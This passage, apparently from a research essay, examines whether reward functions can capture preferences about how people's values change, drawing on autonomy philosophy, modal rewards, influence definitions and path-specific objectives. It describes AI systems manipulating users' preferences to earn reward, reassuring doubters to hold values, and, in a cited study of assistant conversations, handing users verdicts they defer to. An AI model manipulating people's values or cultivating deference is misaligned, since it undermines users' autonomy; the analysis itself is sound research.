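We can apply this to Ines and Tomas by including the record in the middle states, "B by reflection" and "B by coercion", but not in the final states, A and B. An agent that keeps reflected changes and undoes coerced ones ends at B from the first middle state and at A from the second, although it could have reached either final state from both. Someone who cares only about the final state would therefore choose this rule only if they considered A and B equally good. This holds even though the agent knows what happened to Tomas.

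If the record survives to the end, there are four final states instead of two. The two middle states no longer lead to any of the same final states, so no inconsistency can arise, and the theorem permits the rule again. Allowing rewards along the way has a similar effect, because we can then reward whatever the policy does. The theorem excludes policies only when we can neither split the final states nor reward individual steps.

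### Restrictions that give the claim content

One such restriction is a small memory, fixed in advance. Suppose ten yes-or-no facts about a person's past might matter, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible pasts. For each one, the agent can keep or undo the change in values, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules. Each rule is favoured by some history utility. If the state records only whether the latest change came from coercion, four rules remain. The reward then has to treat all coerced people with the same present values alike, whether the threats came from a cult last year or from parents thirty years ago. Many people would reject that, so the claim that one bit is enough is substantive.

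We have to fix what the memory records before we look at the behaviour. Otherwise we could define the bit as "this is a case in which the agent undoes the change", and a single bit would fit every one of those rules. Keeping the memory small therefore doesn't prevent this unless we also have an independent reason for each distinction. Broome's rule is one way to require such a reason.

In *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, Ronny Fernandez suggests another restriction, that we should describe something as a maximiser only if that is the most efficient way to predict it. For the twitching robot, a program that prints "twitch" over and over is shorter than one that models the world and then looks up a utility that rewards exactly those twitches. The utilities in the table above have the same defect, because we must already know the rule to write one down. A utility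 that correctly applies a single penalty for coercion across thousands of different lives would do better by this measure. Shah replied that efficiency depends on who is predicting, since many people without technical training understand their laptops best as pursuing goals. Fernandez had partly anticipated this by noting that, if we measure efficiency by program length, the choice of programming language changes the result by at most a constant.

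### Do traces put the past into the present?

Perhaps the state already contains information about the past, so nobody needs to add it. Threats leave traces such as memories, letters and lasting wariness. In classical physics, the complete state of a closed system even determines its past, so a sufficiently detailed description of the present would always distinguish a world in which someone threatened Tomas from one in which nobody did. A reward on complete physical states could then express any process preference.

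Whether the present state determines the past depends on the laws of nature, and the concept of a state doesn't guarantee it. In John Conway's Game of Life, where cells on a grid switch on and off by fixed rules, many different patterns turn into the same next pattern, so someone who knew the whole present pattern still couldn't tell which one came before. The four-path example works the same way, since "reflect" and "coerce" lead to exactly the same B.

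Even if traces of the past never disappear completely from our world, the state in a usable model is far from a complete physical description. If the group burned its letters, the smoke might in principle still determine the letters' contents, but no agent could recover them from it. A reward that depended on the smoke would have to reconstruct the letters from it, so it would in effect be a history utility, and a far less convenient one than a reward with a one-bit record. Coarser descriptions are easier to work with because they treat different situations as the same state, including some situations with different pasts.

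Most people probably treat traces of the past mainly as evidence of what happened. Suppose Tomas loses all memory of the threats, his fear fades, his friends return and every document disappears. If people cared only about traces, they would have no reason left to undo the change. Now suppose Ines wakes up with vivid false memories of threats, and someone has planted letters to match. People who cared only about traces would want her devotion undone too. I expect most would instead want someone to correct her memories and leave her values alone.

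Traces can also matter in their own right. Living in fear is bad whatever caused it, and some of the 8 points between "reflect, keep" and "coerce, keep" may be for the fear and the lost friends. To find out how many, we can ask what keeping B would be worth if someone repaired all of that. If the answer is 7, and undoing the change is still worth 5, then the person wanted the change undone because of its after-effects. A Markov reward can express this with a state that includes fear and friendships but omits the past. If the answer is 4, they would still want the change undone even when nothing in Tomas's present life was wrong, so the reward must depend on a record of what happened to him.

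## What distinguishes reflection from coercion

So far a single bit has recorded what happened to Ines and Tomas, and its value was clear. The value is less clear when someone converts after years of gentle pressure from a spouse, or loses interest in a music career after several orchestras turn him down. Somebody has to decide whether to record these changes as "reflection" or "coercion".

Philosophers discuss the difference between reflection and coercion as a question of personal autonomy, which is roughly living by motives that are one's own. They disagree about which facts make a value someone's own, and the answer affects what a reward function needs as input. If those facts are about the person's present mind, the function needs a good description of that mind and no memory. If they are about the past, it needs a record of them, and theories differ on how large that record has to be.

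### Endorsement in the present

Harry Frankfurt proposed the most influential theory of the first kind in a 1971 paper, *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. People have desires about what to do, such as a desire to smoke a cigarette, and desires about which of those desires should move them. A smoker who hates his craving acts against part of himself when he lights up, unlike one who is happy with it. On Frankfurt's view, a desire is a person's own if they want it to be the one they act on, and he later added that they must want this wholeheartedly. Frankfurt was explaining freedom of the will, but other philosophers adopted the idea as a model of autonomy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*.

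Related theories replace the higher-order desire with something else that represents the person's point of view, such as their judgements about what is worth doing, their plans or the things they care about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) calls all of these theories "coherentist", because their only test of a motive is whether it fits with the rest of the mind. In these theories, it doesn't matter how the person acquired the endorsing attitude or whether the attitude is sensible.

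A reward can follow this theory if we split the state with values B into two, according to whether the person endorses having those values. If they do, "keep" earns 10 and "undo" earns 6; if they don't, "keep" earns 2 and "undo" earns 5. This reward doesn't refer to the past. A theory that relies on settled commitments may need a little memory, since a commitment made yesterday can feel the same as one held for twenty years. Otherwise, the state only needs to describe the person's present mind in enough detail.

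Suppose Ines and Tomas both endorse their devotion wholeheartedly. This reward then treats them alike, and a follower of Frankfurt would accept that. The follower could still condemn what the group did by assigning the coercion a one-time penalty, which an ordinary Markov reward can express, while holding that Tomas's current values are his own, so he should keep them. Frankfurt's followers and people who want coerced changes undone therefore disagree only about whether Tomas should keep those values.

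Someone who thinks that history matters could still use endorsement as evidence of it. Suppose 90% of people who changed by reflection endorse their new values, 60% of coerced people do too, and each route accounts for half of all changes. Suppose also that keeping a reflective change has a utility of 10 and undoing it 6, while keeping a coerced change has a utility of 2 and undoing it 5. Keeping endorsed changes and undoing the others then yields 6.4 on average, compared with 6 for keeping everything. But if coercers improve their methods until everyone they coerce endorses the result, the average falls to 5.8. Endorsement is weak evidence about where a value came from, because indoctrination aims to produce endorsement.

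Adding more levels of reflection doesn't help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes the objection that oppression or manipulation can taint people's judgements about their desires as easily as the desires themselves. A third level would then be needed to check the second, a fourth to check the third, and so on. The reward would have to describe the present mind in ever more detail, and it still couldn't distinguish Ines from Tomas if the group had influenced every level.

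Other theories look at whether a person can question their own attitudes. If an education has destroyed that ability, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, the person's "programmers" seem to be in charge. This ability is also largely a fact about the present, so a state could include it. Checking for it would identify many real cults, but not the one in the example, since Tomas can still go back. Incompatibilists hold the more radical view that any cause outside our control undermines autonomy. If Ines's temperament and reading determined where she ended up, her change fails their test as well, and the bit no longer distinguishes reflection from coercion.

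### Ann and Beth

The standard counterexample to theories like Frankfurt's comes from Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and loves it. Beth is just as talented but, after years of careful thought, cares more about other things. Their dean wants Beth to publish more and hires brainwashers, who find out what drives Ann, secretly give Beth the same values, and erase whatever competed with them. When Beth then reflects on her way of life, she endorses it as fully as Ann endorses hers.

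If only the present mind matters, Ann and Beth are equally autonomous. Mele thinks only Ann is autonomous, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacity to assess and control her own values. In *Carving a Life From Legacy*, Cyr (2018) considers someone who commits a terrible crime just after being brainwashed. If we discovered the brainwashing, many of us would say he hadn't acted freely, even if he wanted to have the desire that moved him.

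Bypassing describes Beth's case better than Tomas's. A threat works through its victim's reasoning by giving him a good reason to profess devotion, which he may weigh sensibly. But it gives him no reason to think that devotion matters more than his career. If he came to think so anyway, through fear, isolation and repetition, then that later step bypassed his judgement even though the threat didn't. A detector applied only at the moment of the threat would miss that step.

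Mele makes an exception for bypassing that people arrange for themselves, as when a smoker pays a hypnotist to remove the craving. Even with this exception, the record needs only one bit, because all that matters is whether somebody bypassed the person's judgement without that person's request.

One bit may be too crude, though. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, describes Phil, a kind man who has long believed, for philosophical reasons, that nobody deserves praise or blame. One night, surgeons implant the opposite belief. The next morning he helps to build a house for charity, as he often does, and for the first time thinks he deserves some credit. The surgeons bypassed Phil's judgement, but few people would conclude that he isn't responsible for his good deed. That conclusion seems more plausible for a very kind woman who worked hard to become kind, wakes up with the values of a ruthless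 killer and acts on them.

The difference seems to be that the surgeons left Phil's kindness alone. The condition that Mele defends therefore mentions much more than bypassing. It says that people aren't responsible for an action if four things are true:

- For years, their values ruled out even wanting to act that way.
- They were responsible for having those values.
- Recent manipulation, to which they didn't consent and for which they aren't responsible, radically transformed their values and made the action attractive.
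- Because of the transformation, they either couldn't bring themselves to act otherwise, or could do so only through values that the manipulation also produced.

A record that supports this test has to contain the old values, how long the person held them and whether the person helped form them. If ten systems of values are possible, recording the old one alone takes between three and four bits. An agent that wants to undo a change needs to know the old values anyway to restore them. The four-path example obscures the need to record them because everyone in it starts with values A.

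### Agents without a past

Such cases did not persuade Frankfurt. In a passage that Mele quotes, he wrote that if someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire, "it really does not matter how he got that way" as far as moral responsibility goes. The person must also have integrated the desire into the rest of their psychology, but that is also a fact about their present state.

Michael McKenna supports a limited version of this reply with an argument about children. Nobody chooses the values they start out with. If one small child is naturally kind and another is kind because manipulators replaced his nasty values overnight, both are kind by luck, so McKenna doubts that the difference affects how responsible they are for their first moral actions. Mele answers with the reverse case, in which manipulators give the naturally kind child nasty values overnight. It would seem unfair to blame him for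 being cruel the next morning, because he had already learned a little from the consequences of his actions and probably wouldn't have been cruel without the manipulators.

An agent with no history is a more serious problem for historical theories. Mele's own example is Athena, who comes into existence as an adult with beliefs, desires and values, and can drop any of them at will. It seems possible that her values are her own from the first moment. If so, owning a value doesn't require any particular past.

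Mele concludes that we should require an agent to lack a bad history, rather than to have a good one. Athena passes this test because nobody has manipulated her. Mele isn't sure that a being like Athena is possible, and he takes no position on a similar case, in which a cloned body receives a copy of somebody's psychology and lives for one minute. Other philosophers do require a good history. John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, for example, hold that people must have come to see themselves as agents, and as fair targets of praise and blame, in an appropriate way and on the basis of evidence.

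In a reward machine, this dispute is mostly about the starting state. If only a bad history counts, the record starts at "clear" and manipulation changes it. If people need a good history, the record starts at "not yet" and changes to "clear" only after they do something such as examine the value and accept it. Ines and Tomas get the same records either way, but someone who absorbed her parents' politics as a child and has never thought about them does not. With the first starting state, her record is clear and the reward favours leaving her alone. With the second, her record stays at "not yet", and if the reward treats that like "coerced", it favours undoing much of what people learn in childhood. The starting state also determines how to treat a stranger whose past the agent knows nothing about.

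### What the person would say about the process

In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), John Christman lets the person who went through a process judge it. A desire is a person's own if they didn't resist its development when they paid attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if they had. Nothing can have inhibited their self-reflection at the time, and the reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. In later versions, a value is roughly a person's own if they wouldn't feel alienated from it on learning how they came to have it.

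Christman's condition handles the spouse's gentle pressure better than a list of forbidden methods could. Looking back on those years, some converts would feel loved and patiently taught, while others would feel worn down. The condition can classify these cases differently even if the spouses did exactly the same things.

A record of the past is not enough to tell whether the condition is met. Suppose two people went through identical years of pressure and neither has ever thought about it. If they found out, one would be grateful and the other horrified. As long as neither finds out, their histories may contain exactly the same states and actions, in which case any history utility U(ξ) assigns them the same value. To separate them, the model must include how each would react to information they don't have. A modeller could add this disposition to the cognitive state θ, but would then have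 to discover it without any behaviour that reveals it.

We could tell the person how their values changed and record their actual reaction, instead of relying on a hypothetical one. But telling them also changes them, and the original difficulty returns, because a coerced person's reaction may be a product of the coercion. If somebody told Beth about the brainwashers, she might well be delighted, since by the values they gave her they did her a great favour. Christman's requirement that nothing inhibits self-reflection is meant to exclude such cases, but to apply it we have to know what the brainwashers did to her capacity to reflect, and the history of her values alone doesn't contain that.

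### Wants that shrink to fit

Nobody manipulated the musician who lost interest after the orchestras turned him down. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, Jon Elster calls such preferences adaptive. People's wants adjust to what they can get, through a process they neither intend nor notice. Elster contrasts this with learning, and with character planning, in which people deliberately work on their own desires.

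The musician's change may be adaptive, or he may have learned from the auditions that he dislikes orchestral life. Elster suggests that learned preferences tend to survive when the options change, while adaptive ones tend to reverse. If an orchestra offers the musician a job and his old ambition comes straight back, the change was probably adaptive. Without such an offer, we may be unable to tell from his history which it was.

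Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, cite a related view of the philosopher Ben Colburn, who objects to subliminal or unconscious changes because people who undergo them can't correctly understand why they have the preferences they do. Learning and character planning pass this test, but what happened to Beth doesn't. The test's implications for Tomas are much less clear, because he may understand perfectly well that the group threatened him. A test for hidden causes catches the musician's change but may miss Tomas's, while a test for other people's interference catches Tomas's but may miss the musician's. A designer who objects to both kinds of change therefore needs a machine that detects both, although one bit can still store the result if the reward treats them alike.

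### Preferences about preference change

Perhaps the person should decide which methods count as acceptable. Franklin and colleagues distinguish two kinds of preference people have about their own preferences. Meta-preferences are about which preferences to have, as when someone wishes they didn't have a racist instinct. Preference-change preferences are process preferences applied to oneself, about how one's preferences form. In the four-path example, wanting to be devout is a meta-preference, and wanting to become devout only by reflection is a preference-change preference.

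Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, apply this to the software that chooses which videos or songs to show people. Such software can change what its users like, and some users welcome that. One of the two authors, for example, dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them. Ashton and Franklin therefore want the software to find out which changes people want, rather than a ban on all changes. They also want it to ask for consent before making a recommendation that would alter someone's preferences, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. They call a change manipulative if an outside party causes it deliberately and without permission, whether or not the method is secret. By this definition, the change in Tomas is manipulative even if he remembers the threats clearly.

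Recording whether someone consented in advance adds one bit to the record and accounts for differences between people. A strict monastery might be just what one novice wants and unbearable to another. But the bit is easy to abuse. Ashton and Franklin point out that software that obeys people's meta-preferences could change those first, and then change their ordinary preferences with full permission. Suppose a group spends a year persuading Tomas that strong leaders ought to shape their followers' beliefs, and then asks whether it may shape his. He agrees, and his consent is recorded. Detecting this manipulation would require the record to include how he came to hold the view that made him agree, and perhaps how he came to hold whatever led to that view. This is a regress like Frankfurt's, but it goes back in time instead of up through levels of desire.

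### Degrees of self-determination

In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, Nora Ammann replaces the yes-or-no question with a matter of degree. Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. (The corresponding mistakes in the four-path example are leaving Tomas as he is and undoing what Ines worked out.) Legitimacy depends only on the process of change, specifically on how far people determine it themselves and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it.

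Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. The first suspects there is something to appreciate in it and spends weeks listening closely. The second joins a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. The third watches whatever a recommender system offers and is obsessed with jazz a few weeks later. The third case is meant to be unclear, because nobody forced the viewer, but the system may have made it harder to stop and think.

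Measuring a degree of coercion over time requires a running quantity, which can be computed in more than one way. Suppose we give a person a self-determination score each month, from 0 for no control over the process to 1 for complete control. Tomas scores 0.8 in his first month with the group, then 0.5, then 0.1. A woman under steady pressure from her family scores 0.4 in all three months. With the linear utilities used earlier for degrees of coercion, undoing a change is better once the degree of coercion exceeds 4/7, which means a self-determination score below 3/7, or about 0.43.

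| | Average score | Verdict | Lowest score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomas | 0.47 | Keep | 0.1 | Undo |
| Woman under family pressure | 0.40 | Undo | 0.4 | Undo |

Using the average oddly implies that Tomas should stay as he is while somebody under milder pressure should not, because his easy first month makes up for the last one. Using the lowest score avoids this and requires storing only one number, while the average also requires a count of the months. But then one bad month outweighs ten years of free reflection. Neither rule is obviously right, and Ammann doesn't offer a formula.

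A reader of the sequence raised a harder problem, in which a pill makes people slightly more like a mass murderer and comes with a million dollars. Each pill makes the next one more tempting, so a prudent person might take one and sign a contract that stops their later self from taking more. The later self may then object to the contract, although the earlier self set up this conflict knowingly and freely. The score is high if it measures who set up the arrangement, but low if it measures whether the person can still change course, because the contract was meant to prevent that. A single running number can't represent both, and someone who stores two numbers still has to decide how much each should count, which depends on whether the earlier or the later self has the authority to decide.

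Ammann acknowledges that the criterion is only a starting point and has drawbacks. For instance, it would forbid pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, unless people could back out.

### How much each theory has to remember

The theories differ a great deal in what they require of a record:

| What makes a value one's own | What the record must contain | Memory needed |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsing it now | Nothing about the past | None |
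| No unrequested bypassing of one's judgement | Whether such bypassing happened | One bit |
| Consent before the change | Whether the person agreed | One bit |
| No radical reversal through manipulation | The bypassing, plus the old values, how long they lasted and who shaped them | Several bits or more |
| Enough self-determination along the way | How much control the person had so far | A running quantity |
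| Not rejecting the process on learning of it | The process, and how the person would react to it | More than the whole history |

A reward on present states can express the first theory. Rewards on augmented states can express the next four if something supplies the right labels as events happen. Even those labels may be hard to supply, because whether a person *could* have stopped is a question about what didn't happen. A reward that depends only on the history cannot express the last theory unless the states in that history describe how people would respond to things they never learn.

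None of this shows which theory is correct, and a designer shouldn't choose one because it needs less memory. Still, Beth's case is strong evidence against using present endorsement alone, and Phil's case suggests that a single bit for bypassing would flag too many value changes.

### Value judgements in real conversations

Someone has to apply all of these theories to actual people. The largest attempt at something close to this is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which took a random sample of 1,499,397 consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the remaining 110,233 without any person reading them.

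The ratings covered three ways a conversation might disempower someone, by distorting their beliefs about reality, their value judgements or their actions. For value judgements, the definition concerns authenticity. In one of the paper's examples, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. They know the forest's ecological value, but a conversation with an AI system puts them under unconscious pressure to prioritise economic needs. Their judgement is distorted if it departs from their own values.

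A transcript rarely reveals what someone's own values are, so Sharma and colleagues measured the potential for distortion instead. Their scale for value judgements has four levels, which mainly depend on how far users hand their judgement over:

- None: the assistant helps users to work out what they think.
- Mild: users occasionally ask for a moral opinion but remain in charge.
- Moderate: users regularly check their judgements against the assistant's.
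- Severe: users treat the assistant's values as more authoritative than their own, for instance by asking more than 40 times whether they are a good person.

High stakes and very confident answers raise the rating, and pushback from the user lowers it. The scale excludes reassurance in a crisis and agreement with a judgement the user had already made.

Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations were rated severe for value judgements. The most common severe problem, distorted beliefs about reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe ratings of any of the three kinds were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%. In a typical severe case, users repeatedly asked whether they were in the wrong, and the assistant called their partners "toxic" or "manipulative" and told them to leave. Users nearly always asked for these verdicts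 and rarely disputed them.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that distortion had occurred, such as expressions of regret. They found these for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for actions in 0.018%, but found none for value judgements. Finding none is weak evidence that no one's value judgements were distorted. The method could detect a distortion only if users recognised it and mentioned it in the same conversation, and the researchers had no confirmed example on which to test that part of the classifier. The method would miss someone in Beth's position, who would have nothing to regret.

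To check the main ratings, a person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, which gave 350 comparisons. The model's rating matched the person's 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. The 96% is less impressive than it sounds, because on a four-level scale, a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". The 50 conversations were in English and came from a set in which the researchers had deliberately included extra severe cases, so they can't be used to estimate how often the model wrongly flags a conversation when real cases are as rare as one in several thousand. In a separate test, the first filter discarded about 12% of the conversations that the full method would have rated moderate or severe for one of the three distortions. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise, or as applying to other AI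 systems.

The definition of a distorted value judgement compares the judgement with the person's authentic values, whereas the rating scale mostly measures how the person reached it. A user who asks for a verdict on every quarrel gets a high rating even if each verdict matches what they would have concluded alone. A user who never asks for an opinion but is gently nudged by the assistant gets a mild rating at most, even though this is the kind of influence in the forest example and the closest to what happened to Beth.

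The scale is a running quantity in the sense used above. It depends on how often users hand over their judgement, how much is at stake and whether they resist, so it resembles Ammann's criterion more than Frankfurt's or Christman's. But it resets with each conversation. Forty anxious questions in one evening count as severe, while the same forty spread over forty evenings would probably count as mild each time. A slow change of values is more likely to follow the second pattern.

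User approval wouldn't reliably show whether a change was the user's own. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, Sharma and colleagues found that those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of positive ratings than average. An agent that took a thumbs-up as proof would be applying a crude version of the endorsement test, and it would tend to approve of the conversations in which people had deferred most to the AI.

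## Facts about alternatives and influence that the actual history leaves out

Lena and Marta each spend a year at a religious retreat and come home devout. They hear the same talks, read the same books and have the same doubts, and neither asks to leave. The staff would have driven Lena to the station if she had asked, but they would have locked the gate to stop Marta.

Many people would say that Lena's new values are more fully her own. But both women went through the same states and actions in the same order, so every history utility U(ξ) gives them the same number. A better memory wouldn't help, because nothing happened to Marta that didn't also happen to Lena. They differ only in what could have happened. Other process preferences concern what would have happened, such as the wish that an AI system leave one's values as they would have been without it. (Christman's test is also of this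 kind, since it asks how people would react if they learned where their values came from.)

### What could have happened

Philosophers distinguish categorical facts, about what is actually so, from modal facts, about what could or must be so. Skalse and Abate call a task modal if it depends on modal facts. Their main example is the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state". An agent can obey this without ever going back, as long as it always could. A similar preference about values would be that one's values never change in a way one couldn't reverse.

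An ordinary Markov reward depends on the state and the action. A modal reward R◇(s, a, τ) also depends on the transition function τ, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. For example, an agent might receive 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering a state from which it can't get back to the start. The transition function determines which states prevent the agent from returning.

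For the retreats, suppose that a change in values should stand if the person could have left, and that someone should undo it otherwise. We can reuse the earlier numbers:

| Transition function | Result of asking to leave | Reward for "keep" | Reward for "undo" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open retreat (Lena) | The person goes home | 10 | 6 |
| Closed retreat (Marta) | The person stays at the retreat | 2 | 5 |

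Skalse and Abate proved that for any modal reward and any one transition function, some ordinary Markov reward ranks all policies as the modal reward does. They also proved that no single ordinary Markov reward does this for every transition function, unless the modal reward is "vacuous".

To prove the first half, we fix τ and read off the rewards. "Keep" earns 10 and "undo" earns 6 in an environment that contains only the open retreat, while they earn 2 and 5 in one that contains only the closed retreat. Each of these is an ordinary Markov reward. A modal reward is "vacuous" if a single ordinary reward ranks policies the same way it does in every environment, and the second half follows directly from this definition. The theorem is therefore informative only for modal rewards that we can show are not vacuous. The modal reward for the retreats is not vacuous, because a single ordinary reward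 for both would have to satisfy both r(keep) > r(undo) at the open retreat and r(keep) < r(undo) at the closed one.

So this impossibility arises only when a designer wants to use one reward in several environments. In the four-path example, by contrast, no Markov reward worked even in a single, fully known environment.

Suppose instead that one agent deals with both women in the same environment. A single transition function must then give two different results for the same request, which it can do only if the state includes whether the staff would open the gate. But then the women's histories differ after all, and a one-bit record of the gate is enough for a Markov reward. (A model could leave out the gate and treat the result of asking as a matter of chance, but in that model Lena and Marta would have had the same chance of getting out.)

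Skalse and Abate think the first half of their theorem has little practical use. To write the ordinary reward for "always be able to return", a designer would have to list by hand every state from which a return is possible. That requires a detailed model of the environment, but reinforcement learning is meant to let designers give an agent a task in an environment nobody has fully described. For value change, the designer would have to know in advance which communities let people leave.

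They also explain why a designer might prefer a modal instruction to a simpler one. An agent that learns in a simulation to avoid unsafe states may still enter one if the simulation underestimates some danger, whereas an agent that avoids states *close to* unsafe ones has a margin for error. Similarly, an agent that keeps changes in values reversible can do less lasting harm if it misjudges which changes came from coercion.

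### Learning what is possible

An agent could learn some modal facts itself. Skalse and Abate sketch a method based on affordances, which are side tasks the agent could carry out from its current state. Each side task has its own reward and discount factor. The agent estimates the best value it could achieve on each side task, and the main reward may depend on that value.

To measure the ability to return to values A, the side task could give a reward of 1 for each arrival at A. One of Skalse and Abate's formulas multiplies the main reward by tanh(V), which is 0 when V is 0 and approaches 1 as V grows. Keeping B would then earn almost the full reward of 10 if moving between A and B is easy, and nothing if there is no way back to A.

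The method uses a learning rule that can estimate the value of one policy while the agent follows another, so the agent needn't spend its time on the side task. But it does have to keep trying the relevant actions. To find out whether people can reverse a change in their values, the agent would have to reverse some such changes or watch someone else do so. Skalse and Abate expect the method to find an optimal policy in small environments, but they haven't implemented it, and they worry that an agent focused on its main reward would explore too little to estimate V well.

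Applying this to Marta raises two further difficulties. First, V measures what is possible now, so a reward for what she *could have done* last year would need a record of last year's V. Second, the transition function describes what follows from the agent's own actions, so if the agent is an AI assistant, a modeller has to give Marta actions of her own before the model can represent whether she could refuse.

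Besides their result on weighted sums of several objectives, Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward can't express the standard forms of risk aversion towards another reward's returns when the discount factor is at least 0.5.

### What would have happened anyway

Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with an inaction policy, under which the AI system always does nothing. Their definitions concern a person's cognitive state θ, which includes values, beliefs and mood:

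- The natural evolution of θ is the probability distribution over sequences θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … under the inaction policy.
- A policy influences the person if it leads to a different distribution.
- An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal for it influences the person.

Suppose an assistant talks to people who have come home from a retreat with values B. In the first month, 20% of them begin to doubt. If the assistant does nothing, the doubters return to values A in the second month. If it reassures them, they go back to B. We can compare the inaction policy with a policy of doing nothing unless someone doubts:

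| Sequence of cognitive states | Always do nothing | Reassure only doubters |
|---|---|---|
| B, B, B | 80% | 80% |
| B, doubt, A | 20% | 0% |
| B, doubt, B | 0% | 20% |

The distributions differ, so the second policy influences people. But 80% of people have the same history under both policies, in which they never doubt and the assistant never acts. We can't tell from this history which policy produced it, because the policies differ only in what the assistant would have done if the person had doubted. Influence is therefore a property of a policy rather than a single history.

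If the assistant gets a reward of 1 for each person who has values B at the end, its average reward is 0.8 if it does nothing and 1 if it reassures doubters. It therefore reassures them under every optimal policy, so this objective creates an incentive for influence.

The definition can also miss influence on individuals. Suppose 30% of people would move from A to B without the assistant. Encouragement raises this to 60%, and discouragement lowers it to zero. If the assistant tosses a fair coin for each person to decide whether to encourage or discourage them, 30% of people still move to B. By Carroll and colleagues' definition the assistant has no influence, even though it puts pressure on everybody. To object to this, we would have to know what each person would have done without the pressure, and we can't learn that from percentages for the whole group.

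Influence isn't always bad. Teachers and therapists are supposed to change how people's minds develop, and the natural evolution of someone's values may include coercion by others. If an assistant does nothing, the group that threatened Tomas gets what it wanted, but helping him recover his old values counts as influence. If inaction in the four-path example means "keep", an assistant that avoids all influence gives up whatever it could have gained by undoing coerced changes.

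### Removing the incentive to change people

A designer may worry less about influence in general than about a system that changes people's values *in order to* earn more reward. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a way to remove that incentive. They call part of a state "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberately influencing it can easily cause harm, and they give political beliefs as an example. They would rather give a recommender system no incentive to influence people's preferences than an incentive to instil the right ones, since someone would have to specify which ones are right.

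A path-specific objective keeps the reward function but changes how the agent calculates what an action will achieve. Let z be the delicate part of the state. To evaluate an action, the agent computes the return it would get if it took that action but z developed as it would have under some default action. Causal paths from the action through z to the reward therefore don't count.

In their illustration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. An agent with the path-specific objective evaluates its plans as if the person stayed on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long route. Subtracting a penalty of 11 for pushing would leave the ordinary agent with −1 and the other with 1. The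 path-specific objective keeps the agent from pushing without anyone having to set that penalty.

The agent still responds to changes it didn't plan. If the person falls into the river, it takes the short route. When Farquhar and colleagues made the agent choose a random action 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person by accident, took advantage of this, and averaged 1.43.

For value change, the equivalent is an assistant that wouldn't convert Tomas in order to sell him devotional books, but would sell them to him once the group had converted him. It would also have no reason to help him recover his old values, because the calculation ignores any gain from changing his values in either direction. A path-specific objective therefore expresses the preference that nobody should use changes in one's values as a means to an end, but not the preference that someone should undo coerced changes.

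Experiments can't determine these objectives, except for effects over a single step. The objectives depend on a situation that never occurs, in which a person experiences the agent's action but has the values they would have had without it. To calculate them, the designer needs a simulation or further assumptions about how people respond.

Removing an incentive also doesn't prevent side effects. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with simulated recommender systems, which earned a reward of 1 for each click and chose among ten types of article for ten types of user. Users became more interested in whatever they saw, and copies of the most successful systems regularly replaced the least successful ones. With path-specific objectives, users' preferences drifted less and the systems recommended about as accurately as before. But the preferences still drifted, and did so somewhat even when the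 recommendations were completely random.

The method is safe only if the delicate part of the state is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. The simulated people's interests weren't stable, and it would be hard to prove that real preferences are. Carroll and colleagues therefore use a broader definition of incentives that includes side effects. Under their definition, even an objective that rewards only random behaviour can create an incentive for influence if that behaviour changes how people's values develop.

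### What counts as doing nothing

Both approaches compare the agent's behaviour with a baseline. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three, and the recommender experiment used a version of each:

| Baseline | What the agent assumes about the protected values | Version in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | They develop as they would under a trusted default policy | Recommend articles at random |
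| State | They follow a rule for how they tend to develop | Each user's favourite topic becomes slightly more popular with them |
| Fixed | They stay as they are | Preferences stay at their starting point |

All three baselines reduced the drift by similar amounts, though the policy baseline did slightly better. It is also the most principled, but it requires a simulation good enough to predict how people would develop under a policy that nobody is following. The incentive returns if whichever baseline the designer chooses depends on the agent's action.

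Outside a simulation, the choice of baseline can decide whether there is any influence. Suppose that 10% of readers would move from A to B without a news app, 20% with an app that picks articles at random, and 40% with one that shows the most popular articles. A new app under which 20% move has influence compared with having no app or showing the most popular articles, but none compared with picking articles at random. Carroll and colleagues face this choice in an example where a recommender offers either news or clickbait. They treat news as inaction because a system based on users' votes would show it by default, and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. They recommend extra caution about possible influence where inaction is especially hard to define.

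There may be no neutral option. Parents who decide never to discuss religion with a child still affect the child's values. The timing of the baseline is another problem, because a baseline that starts from people's current values treats earlier changes as given. For Tomas, a baseline fixed today would protect the values that the group gave him.

### Where these preferences fit among 17 kinds of objective

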